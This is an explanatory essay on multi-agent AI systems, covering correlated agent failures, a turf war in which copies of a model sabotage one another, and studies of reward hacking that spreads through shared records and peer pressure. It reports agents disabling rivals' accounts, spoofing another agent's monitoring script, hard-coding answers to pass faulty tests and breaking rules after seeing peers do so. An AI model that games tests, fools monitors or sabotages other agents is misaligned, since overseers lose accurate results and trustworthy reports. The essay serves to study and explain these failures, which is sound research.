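Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems found that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in similar circumstances, which can cause trouble even in a pipeline with none of the six faults. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents that could talk to one another were each told to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

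Such habits are harmless in one agent, but in a group they remove the protection that comes from members making different mistakes. If five agents each make a certain bad choice with probability 0.1 and decide independently, all five make it with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If they always decide alike, that probability rises to one in ten.

The effect was severe in a test with job queues, where agents competed for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. This is a good tactic for one agent, but when all of them used it, they flooded the system. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

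Two workers in the olive-oil pipeline might therefore discover independently that the script accepts dead links. Matching shortcuts are thus weak evidence that one agent learned from another, just as Kohli's shared mistakes were weak evidence of copying.

#### A turf war over one program

Anthropic also tested conflicting assignments. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Only one version could end up running, so at most one agent could complete its assignment. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs.

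Some of this was specification gaming of another agent's check. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version to the other agent's monitoring script, so that the script would leave it alone. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 replaced sabotage with a contest that the fastest version would win. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the jobs their users had given them.

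The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98 percent of Mythos 5's ended in a truce, while most of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's ended by force or never settled. Every model received the same conflicting instructions, so the instructions created the conflict but did not determine how the agents dealt with it.

### Does the structure cause the shortcuts?

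That result supports an objection to calling the six faults "causes". Whether agents cheat may depend on the model or the prompt, and the structure may hardly matter.

Anthropic's game-building experiment seems to support this. It varied the model, the number of agents and the prompt over 12-hour runs. One prompt told agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive. Every game was bad. The prompts made little difference, but the models differed sharply. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both completed their changes and shared code.

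These results measure coordination, not cheating, but they fit the findings of Shen and colleagues, whose teams varied more with the model and the prompts than with the hierarchy. Lin writes that the supporting software and the models matter "but the prompts matter more". He also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 followed its instructions for longer.

Cursor's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, complicates this. Lin reports that more prompting did not help agents that misused the locks on their shared file, and that 20 agents worked at the speed of one to three. Separating the roles removed many of these problems. Later, one agent had to plan, assign, review, merge and judge whether the project was finished, and it began to claim completion too early. Cursor then gave it fewer jobs. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence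 than an experiment because other parts of the project were also changing, but they show that how the agents were organised affected a behaviour that resembles a shortcut.

Cemri and colleagues changed the roles and layout of two systems while keeping the model fixed. The largest gain they cite was 15.6 percent, for a software-writing system called ChatDev. They conclude that small fixes are not enough, which follows from their results. They also conjecture that better models won't be enough, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results, in which a newer model fixed problems that a new prompt had not.

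Part of the dispute comes from treating the prompt and the structure as separate. When an orchestrator tells a worker that "source not available" is an acceptable answer, it changes a prompt and also removes the first fault. Cursor's agents had instructions to build a browser from scratch and still used some existing libraries. Lin blames the instructions, and a later run that listed the forbidden libraries fixed the problem. But if the pipeline keeps no record of which files a worker opened, changing the verifier's prompt can't supply that information.

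If the factors multiply, as exposure and use did in the BrowseComp formula, there is also no general answer to which matters more. Let $s$ be the share of jobs in which a pipeline's structure offers an undetected shortcut, and let $u$ again be the chance that the model takes one.

| | Careful model, $u = 0.01$ | Careless model, $u = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound structure, $s = 0.1$ | 0.1% | 5% |
| Faulty structure, $s = 0.4$ | 0.4% | 20% |

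Whether the model or the structure seems to matter more depends on which models are compared. In this invented example, changing the model alters the rate fiftyfold and changing the structure alters it fourfold. If the two models had $u = 0.4$ and $u = 0.5$, the structure would seem to matter more. The faulty structure quadruples the rate in every case, so an editor who has already chosen her model can still reduce gaming by fixing the structure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, supports the idea that both the model and the structure matter. Each model had its own pattern of failures, but the failures also depended on how the system's design handled partial outputs.

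The cause of a single bad run is also hard to find. *MAESTRO* notes that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and its language-model judges disagreed about why particular runs had failed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), human experts disagreed about which step had caused a failure, and one language model gave different answers when the researchers asked it several times. The paper argues that several answers may be defensible.

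The invented harvest total in the first fault, for example, had four causes. The paywall made the task impossible, the script rejected an honest reply, the orchestrator kept sending the job back, and the model invented a figure instead of repeating that it had none. Changing any one of these might have prevented the lie, but the editor can change only some of them.

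## Does one agent's cheating spread to the others?

Agents can find the same shortcut independently, so to show that cheating spreads, a researcher has to control which agents see a cheat and compare them with agents that don't. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments on six models, preregistering the design, sample size and predictions of each.

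The total of 20,111 agents across the experiments counts each agent once for every round it worked. One experiment had 2,292 agents but added 9,167 to the total. Counting each agent once in that experiment and in a smaller one lowers the total to about 12,400.

### A faulty test and a shared record

Each agent had to solve a programming problem from ImpossibleBench. In each problem, one expected answer in the visible test file is wrong, so every correct program fails that test. For example, if the task is to add two numbers, one test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. The agent can write a program that adds correctly and fails that test, or it can pass by inserting a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2.

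The rules were the same in every condition. Agents were not allowed to change or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. If an agent could not complete the task as specified, it was to write "ABORT" and explain why.

Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, most of them labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In live teams, a program assigned the labels based only on whether the code passed the visible tests, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected correct solutions, as a weak acceptance test in a real pipeline might.

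Vaid used a detector program to flag possible cheats. Language models that did not know which condition a submission came from then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. Code counted as cheating if it named particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. The detector's flags were right 78 percent of the time in the first experiment and more than 99 percent of the time in the next six, after Vaid revised the detector.

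### From the first cheat to the next

When Vaid told agents that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty and they had no example to copy. If agents cheat independently at that rate, a team of four will contain at least one cheater about 80 percent of the time, since $1 - 0.67^4 \approx 0.80$, and a team of 16 will almost always contain one. So the second round would usually begin with an example of cheating in the record.

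Agents working alone rarely cheated, but 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did so. In a live team, this gap can't show that seeing the cheat caused the cheating, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead the next one to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted records, using the code of an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment and changing one feature at a time. Agents in every condition worked on the same problems, so the problems could not explain any difference between conditions.

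### Changing only the label

An accepted cheat shows the next agent a method that works and signals that the method is approved. Either the method or the signal could lead the agent to copy the cheat. To separate these effects, Vaid showed some agents a cheat labeled "accepted" and others the same code from the same teammate labeled "rejected". Any difference in their rates of cheating, beyond chance, must therefore come from the label.

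Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". The second result is a little ambiguous because an agent that knows the system accepts whatever passes the visible tests can run the rejected code, see it pass, and conclude that the label is wrong.

In another version, the record showed an accepted cheat, then a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Agents copied the cheat less, but we can't tell whether they responded to the reversal or the penalty.

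Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat still cheated. That figure alone doesn't show that seeing the rejected cheat made agents more likely to cheat, because 33 percent had cheated in the first round of the earlier experiment, when they had nothing to copy. This comparison isn't controlled, since the two experiments differed in other ways. The planted records are better evidence that rejection fails to stop copying.

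### New problems and large networks

Exposure to one cheat also affected later work. Vaid gave agents a first problem whose record either contained an accepted cheat or was empty, then a second problem with an empty record for everyone. On the second problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of the others. The first problem and the agent's own work on it were still in the conversation, so the result shows that a cheat can affect the rest of a conversation. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats have more lasting effects when they enter a shared memory or a training set.

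In the largest experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let the agents work for four rounds. In some networks, each agent saw the work of its six neighbours on a grid. In others, the connections were random. Over the whole experiment, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

If each neighbour had a 44 percent chance of copying a cheater, a cheater with six neighbours would produce $6 \times 0.44 \approx 2.6$ new cheaters in the next round. Cheating grows at first if this number is above 1, then slows once cheaters share neighbours. The true number is probably lower than 2.6, since some of the 44 percent had more than one cheating neighbour. The experiment also contained only about nine networks' worth of agents, and agents in the same network affect one another, so its thousands of observations are weaker evidence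 than the same number of independent ones.

### When cheating dies out

Vaid's tasks are unusually favourable to spreading, because no honest solution can pass. In most work some can, and an agent that sees a few sound solutions next to a cheat has something better to copy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* gives a condition for when a rare cheat spreads. Each agent sees $k$ submissions that passed the test, chosen at random from those of the previous agents. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that an agent cheats on an attempt after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and $u_0$ the chance that it passes honestly after seeing none. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing submissions is multiplied at each step by about

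$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Cheating fades if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and, if exactly one is a cheat, copies it 10 percent of the time. If agents solve 80 percent of tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.625 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 40 percent honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 and cheating spreads, even though the copying rate is the same.

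The researchers, from Meta and Duke University, tested whether cheating spreads by building chains of agents in which only the first had learned to cheat in training. Each later agent saw passing work from the one before it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the cheats to a smaller share of the work. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the first agent left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it increased in one type of chain, and the comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive along the chain.

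The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example. A third of Vaid's first-round agents cheated without one, so in his setting cheating would persist even with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1, because new cheating would keep appearing.

### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent that notices a cheat could warn the others. Vaid first tested a record that included a note from an honest agent explaining that it had aborted the task. The note did not reduce cheating, but the cheat in that record still had its "accepted" label. In a later experiment, an honest agent posted a warning in a team chat, and cheating fell. This second record had no labels, so the two experiments differed both in where the warning appeared and in whether the cheat was labeled "accepted".

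Another experiment separated the effects of these two differences. Agents saw a warning in the record, a warning in the chat or no warning, and the cheat was either accepted or unlabelled, with 84 agents in each of the six combinations. Vaid concludes that a warning worked before the system had accepted the cheat but largely failed afterwards.

Suppose a researcher in the olive-oil pipeline tells the others that an invented link isn't a source. If the script has already passed a note with such a link, the warning might have very little effect, because the other workers can see what kind of note gets through.

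### Differences between models

Four-fifths of Vaid's agents (16,129) ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline percentages mainly describe that model. The last three experiments repeated the most important conditions on four other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The Meta and Duke researchers found large differences between models. They showed 14 models submissions that had passed, written by an agent that had learned to cheat, and gave the models new tasks. The table shows how often six commercial models produced a cheat of their own. The last column covers only tasks that the agent failed on its first attempt and retried after seeing the test results.

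| Model | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | After failing, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt, but it did copy after honest work had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 usually copied on its first attempt when it saw ten examples. With ten examples, copying rates among the three Claude models ranged from 3.8 to 84.9 percent.

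Models may also differ in whether they need to see a peer cheat first. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish newspaper report, describes an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang in which pairs of agents judged each other's work. Agents were supposed to approve work only after reading a full log, but the message limit was too small to send one. GPT-5.6 Luna agents typically broke the rule after a partner had done so and earned a bonus. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents more often decided separately to ignore the rule, without discussing it. Counting rule-breaking pairs would not distinguish these two patterns, though only the first involves one agent following another.

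### How far the results reach

Most of Vaid's experiments planted the first cheat, which is the right way to measure how agents respond to one but doesn't show how often cheats would appear in an ordinary team. Every team also received a problem with a faulty test, and such problems would presumably be only occasional in a real workplace. The tasks were short programming exercises limited to 20 tool calls, and agents doing other work, such as writing an article or researching prices, may respond differently to a colleague's shortcut.

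Vaid's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Vaid plans to release the data and code only when it is published. Vaid also owns part of a start-up that simulates companies made up of many agents. These are not reasons to dismiss a preregistered result of this size, but other researchers will need the planted records to check it.

Two earlier studies found similar effects using other methods. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a cheating peer increased cheating, as in Vaid's experiments. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa reports an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent had to write a finance report but could not open a folder it needed. The agent read updates from ten scripted teammates. It broke the rule in 44 percent of runs when no teammate reversed their position on the rule, and in 98 percent when eight did. Laurmaa tested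 one unnamed model and tuned the scenario so that the rate of rule-breaking would start near 50 percent. Teammates might have much less influence on a model that almost never breaks the rule alone.

### A study that found no copying

*The Troy Moment* reaches the opposite result on a similar task. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven real software faults from ImpossibleBench, each with a protected test that no correct repair could pass. Every agent received a message stating that altering the test would produce a pass and was out of scope. The study varied the rest of the message.

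In one condition, the message added that another agent had altered the test without penalty. In a second, it added that someone had blocked and reversed the other agent's change. A third message falsely claimed that a human had authorised the edit. The table adds up the valid runs across all three models and three combinations of instructions and tools.

| Added message | Runs | Runs in which the agent edited the test |
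|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0 |
| A peer did it, no penalty | 53 | 0 |
| A peer did it, change reversed | 51 | 0 |
| False claim of authorisation | 52 | 3 |

No agent followed a peer's example in 104 runs. The false authorisation led Sol to edit the test twice and Gemini once, though Gemini undid its edit on the next turn. Fable never edited the test and usually reported the problem when the instructions allowed it.

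Several differences could explain why Vaid's agents copied and these didn't. In two of the three set-ups, the instructions told the agent never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation, which rules out the effect Vaid measured. Only 16 of the 53 runs with an unpunished peer lacked that instruction, and finding no edits in so few runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 percent. The message only described what the peer had done, while Vaid's agents could read their teammate's working code. *The Troy Moment* counted only edits to the protected test, so an agent that wrote code for that test's particular inputs, as Vaid's cheaters could, would not have been counted.

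The study also ran teams of three agents that shared a message board, without planting a cheater. When one agent posted a diagnosis of the contradictory test, the others usually checked the relevant code before acting on it. Mixed teams of all three models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sol agents. So honest findings can spread by the same route as cheats. The study leaves to future work what would happen if one member of such a team argued for cheating.

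### Copying, or permission?

Vaid's agents may have inferred from the "accepted" label that the written rule no longer applied, rather than picked up a bad habit. An employee who sees the boss accept a colleague's shortcut might conclude the same. The label's effect supports this explanation, since the code was identical and only the apparent approval changed. Warnings also had little effect once the system had accepted the cheat, perhaps because a teammate's objection carries little weight when whoever runs the system seems to disagree. *The Troy Moment* reports a consistent result, in which a claim of permission swayed a few agents and a peer's example swayed none.

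But this is a poor inference. Vaid's instructions named the forbidden shortcuts and told agents what to do if the task was impossible. Most agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", a label that is hard to see as permission unless they thought it was a mistake.

Laurmaa's experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When teammates insisted that someone had lifted the restriction, the agent broke the rule in 11 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent without their messages. Watching others change course made it break the rule more often. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, so its explanations don't show whether it thought breaking the rule was allowed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were sometimes more explicit. Laurmaa quotes one as writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

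Agents might instead be estimating whether they will be punished. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of buying printer toner for a company. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the fine for breaking the rule was small and unlikely, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 percent of the time. That rose to 92 percent when it learned that a peer had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance in some models, but the change was statistically significant in only two of the twelve.

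A fine shows both that the rule is in force and that breaking it is punished, so this experiment can't fully separate permission from fear of punishment either. Vaid's audit line has the same problem. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some agents a reversed acceptance without a penalty, and others a penalty for something unrelated to the cheat.

Whichever explanation is right, the agents still gamed their tasks, because the definition of gaming does not depend on an agent's motive.

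## How does a shared reward teach agents to coast or copy?

Vaid's agents copied cheats from a teammate's record with no training in between. Training can also teach agents to coast or copy when a developer trains several agents together and gives them one reward for their joint result, because an agent that adds nothing then gets the same reward as the others.

### Hackable proxies

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, as with the worker that invented its notes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards a hackable pair if any such change is possible.

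In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the reward and lower the total value. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic earns more reward than one that cleans the other two rooms, but its work is worth less to the owner.

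Safe simplifications like the first are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Other unhackable proxies always exist if the set of policies is finite, as it is when policies never randomise.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A hackable proxy makes a harmful change possible, but training may never find it. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the definition also covers cases that few people would call reward hacking. For example, the exact negative of the true reward forms a hackable pair with that reward, but nobody would choose the negative as a proxy.

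We can extend the definition to a team by applying it to the joint policy, meaning the choices of all the members together. Each agent controls only its own part of that policy, so we also need to know what each agent gains by changing its part.

### Two agents and one test

Suppose that two agents research the olive-oil article. Each can work or coast, and each receives the whole team reward, minus 0.15 if it works. The deduction might be a penalty for using tokens or time. Some developers do use such penalties. For example, *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, mentions that DeepSeek added a penalty for slowness to the team's reward when training its V4.1-Flash model.

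| Agents that work | Chance that the test passes | True value of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 |

The test often passes an article that only one agent has researched, perhaps because the links look complete. The next table shows what an agent earns from each choice when its reward comes from the test, and what it would earn if its reward were the true value.

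| Source of the reward | Partner works: work | Partner works: coast | Partner coasts: work | Partner coasts: coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| True value | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

Under the test, an agent does better by coasting if its partner works and by working if its partner coasts. In a stable outcome, exactly one agent works, and the reward doesn't determine which. The agents could also each work about 92 percent of the time, but that balance is unstable because if one works slightly more, the other does better by coasting. Under the true value, an agent always does better by working, so both work.

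The test ranks two workers above one and one above none, as the true value does, but the second worker adds 0.3 to the article's value and only 0.1 to the chance of passing. If the effort of working outweighs a gain of 0.1 but not a gain of 0.3, the second agent will coast when rewarded by the test and work when rewarded by the true value.

Self-interest is not the cause here, because a single controller that ran both agents and subtracted both costs from the test result would also leave one idle. It would earn $0.80 - 0.15 = 0.65$ with one worker and $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$ with two. Leaving one agent idle lowers the true value, net of costs, from 0.60 to 0.45, so the test and the true value are a hackable pair once costs are subtracted.

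### Holmström's theorem

Economists know a different reason for coasting in teams. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered a group whose members choose how hard to work and divide everything they produce. They can see the total output but not one another's effort. He proved that no way of dividing the output leads every member to make the efficient effort.

Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short argument for sharing rules that change smoothly with output. Let $x$ be the output, $a_i$ member $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ its cost to that member, and $s_i(x)$ the member's share. Effort is efficient when one more unit of it adds as much to output as it costs:

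$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

A member who cares only about its own share stops instead where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

Both can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so that each member keeps all of any extra output. But the shares add up to the output, so their slopes add up to 1, and with more than one member the slopes can't all equal 1. Border adds that sharing rules with jumps need a different proof.

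A training reward is only a number, so a developer can give the full reward to every agent. The slope is then 1 for everyone, and Holmström's obstacle disappears. Suppose the reward in the two-agent example is the true value, and working subtracts 0.20 from an agent's payoff. With the full reward, an agent whose partner works gets 0.70 by working and 0.60 by coasting. If the two agents split the value equally, it would get 0.25 by working and 0.30 by coasting, even though the improvement to the article would still be worth the extra effort.

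Holmström's team members coast because they divide a correctly measured output, while the agents in the example coast because an undivided reward comes from a faulty test. His solution was to stop dividing the whole output, so that everyone loses when the team falls short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that this doesn't generally produce the best effort from members who dislike risk. Holmström's solution also requires measuring the output correctly, which the faulty test doesn't do.

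### Lazy agents

Agents can learn to coast even when effort isn't penalized. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful while another is still trying out actions. The second agent's attempts hinder the first and lower the team's reward, so training discourages those attempts and the second agent stops improving.

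A shared reward can teach an agent to coast. Suppose a two-player football team earns a reward for each goal, and one player scores with 30 percent of its shots and the other with 10 percent. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that the stronger one could have taken, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It might have reached 30 percent with practice, but the reward for its early shots doesn't reflect that potential.

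Sunehag and colleagues saw a lazy agent emerge when a single learner controlled both members of a team. Agents that learned separately had a different problem because each saw only the part of the game near it and could earn a reward for something its teammate had done out of sight. If an agent happened to be standing still at that moment, it might learn to stand still.

Their remedy was to train the agents to estimate the team's future reward as a sum of separate estimates, one for each agent:

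$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and $a_i$ is its action. On simple two-player games, this worked much better than either a single learner or separate learners. But in a game where agents fetched items through one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network, which makes it harder for one of them to specialise in doing nothing.

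A shared reward can also produce a good division of labour. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which every hider got +1 while all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Hiders learned to build shelters, often with each agent bringing its own box, and teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes in place than a lone hider did. If one hider was visible, the whole team got −1, so a good teammate could not make up for one that coasted. That probably discouraged coasting, whereas in the two-agent example one worker was usually enough to pass the test.

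The same training also led agents to exploit the simulator. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because an agent could move itself and the box without touching the ground. The researchers had expected the contest to end before this stage.

### Credit for the difference an agent makes

Lazy agents are one result of the credit assignment problem, because a team's reward doesn't show what each member contributed. In the two-agent example, the test passes 80 percent of the time when one agent works and the other coasts, and both agents get the same reward.

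A difference reward separates the two cases. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if agent $i$ had contributed nothing:

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a default action, such as coasting. Before costs, an agent that works while its partner coasts now earns $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, and an agent that coasts while its partner works earns $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$.

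The subtracted term contains the default action, not the action that agent $i$ actually took. For fixed choices by the others, it is therefore the same whatever the agent does, and it cancels when we compare two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$:

$$D_i(a_i) - D_i(a_i') = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Coasting is still the agent's best choice. Beside a working partner, an agent that works now earns $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$ under the test and one that coasts earns 0, the same 0.05 gap as when the payoffs were 0.80 and 0.75. If the reward came from the true value, working would earn $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$, so the agent would work. Better credit assignment makes it easier for an agent to learn what the reward favours, but it doesn't correct a wrong test.

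Difference rewards are hard to use directly. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the default action can be difficult to choose, and replaying a task without each agent usually requires a simulator. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. During training, a network estimates the value $Q$ of the whole team's actions in the current state $s$. Each agent's credit is that value minus the average value over everything the agent might have done instead, with the others' actions fixed:

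$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i})).$$

The subtracted term, $b$, again doesn't depend on the action the agent took. Its average effect on the direction of learning is zero, because the probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting $b$ therefore removes noise from the learning signal without changing what the agent learns to pursue. In battles between two teams of five marines in the video game StarCraft, COMA's agents won 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the closest alternative and about 60 percent for agents that learned separately.

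Every agent in those battles received the same reward, consisting mostly of damage inflicted minus half the damage taken, with bonuses for killing enemies and winning. That reward was a proxy for winning. If it had favoured prolonging a fight to inflict more damage, COMA would have preserved that incentive too.

Difference rewards can also give no credit for work that the editor wants. Suppose two researchers independently find the correct harvest total, and the test checks only whether the published figure is right. Removing either researcher would not change the result, so both earn zero, even though the editor wanted two searches to compare.

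### Lazy agents among language models

Language models that train together can become lazy in the same way. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns and both earn a reward for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent began leaving its messages blank, or summarising or copying the planner's.

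To measure an agent's influence, researchers blocked the model from attending to its message and recorded how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell towards zero. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems went from 75.0 to 74.4 percent after training, a difference of three problems, so the fall in influence is better evidence of laziness. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 percent but didn't restore the reasoning agent's influence.

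Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divided the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns so that long conversations would not dominate. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn of the short one counts three times as much, other things being equal. The division works like the penalty for effort in the two-agent example, though nobody intended it. Zhang and colleagues say it also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong. By the same arithmetic, though, a short wrong conversation should also be discouraged more strongly, so the bias seems clearest for right answers.

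Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The researchers also gave credit to messages that influenced the next message, and rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helped. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
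| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Corrected team | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The lazy team did worse than a single agent. The corrected team did better than the single agent on average, although the larger corrected team was slightly behind it on two of the seven benchmarks. Influence is also a proxy, since a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea can. Zhang and colleagues combined influence with the reward for a correct answer.

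Rewards for teamwork can also be gamed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure. It also describes orchestrators that earn a bonus for running agents in parallel and therefore create subagents that do nothing useful. The bonus is meant to encourage division of labour, but it depends on the number of agents rather than the work they do.

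*Avalon-M1* gives reason to doubt that teams need individual credit. It cites earlier work on StarCraft benchmarks in which agents that shared a network and trained only on the team reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate credit methods. Its own agents, which are language models, also train on one collective reward. But ReMA's two agents also shared weights, with different instructions for each role, and one still became lazy. Sharing a network may therefore help but not be enough to prevent laziness.

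### The Stanford project

A 2026 student project at Stanford University tested whether the way a team divides its reward affects how much it games a faulty judge. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents on short programming problems. The agents discussed each problem in a chat that their instructions described as private, then submitted a program. The judge, a smaller model called Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the program and gave a score from 0 to 1, without access to the unit tests.

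The monitor's score was the training reward. Park also ran the real tests but kept the results out of training. The over-reward gap is the monitor's score minus the true pass rate. Each condition had five training runs of 240 steps, and Park then tested the agents on 50 new problems.

| Condition | What determines an agent's credit | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Gap (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
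| One agent | The score | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | The team's score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | The change in the score when a new sample replaces the agent's contribution | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Team, per-agent grade | The monitor's grade for the agent's own contribution | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Counterfactual credit nearly closed the gap. Park concludes that developers should credit each agent for its marginal effect, not with a grade it can earn by copying. Suppose one agent proposes a solution and another restates it in different words. A monitor that grades each contribution separately may grade both highly. Replacing the restatement with a new sample should hardly change the team's score, so counterfactual credit gives the second agent almost nothing.

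The per-agent grade produced a wider gap than counterfactual credit, but the same gap as the plain shared reward. Its gap was also wider than the single agent's, but within the margin of error. Counterfactual credit was about four standard errors better than the per-agent grade, but only about 1.4 standard errors better than the single agent. Park also writes that the effect grew with training, but the difference between the per-agent grade and counterfactual credit barely changed, from 0.21 at step 120 to 0.22 at step 240.

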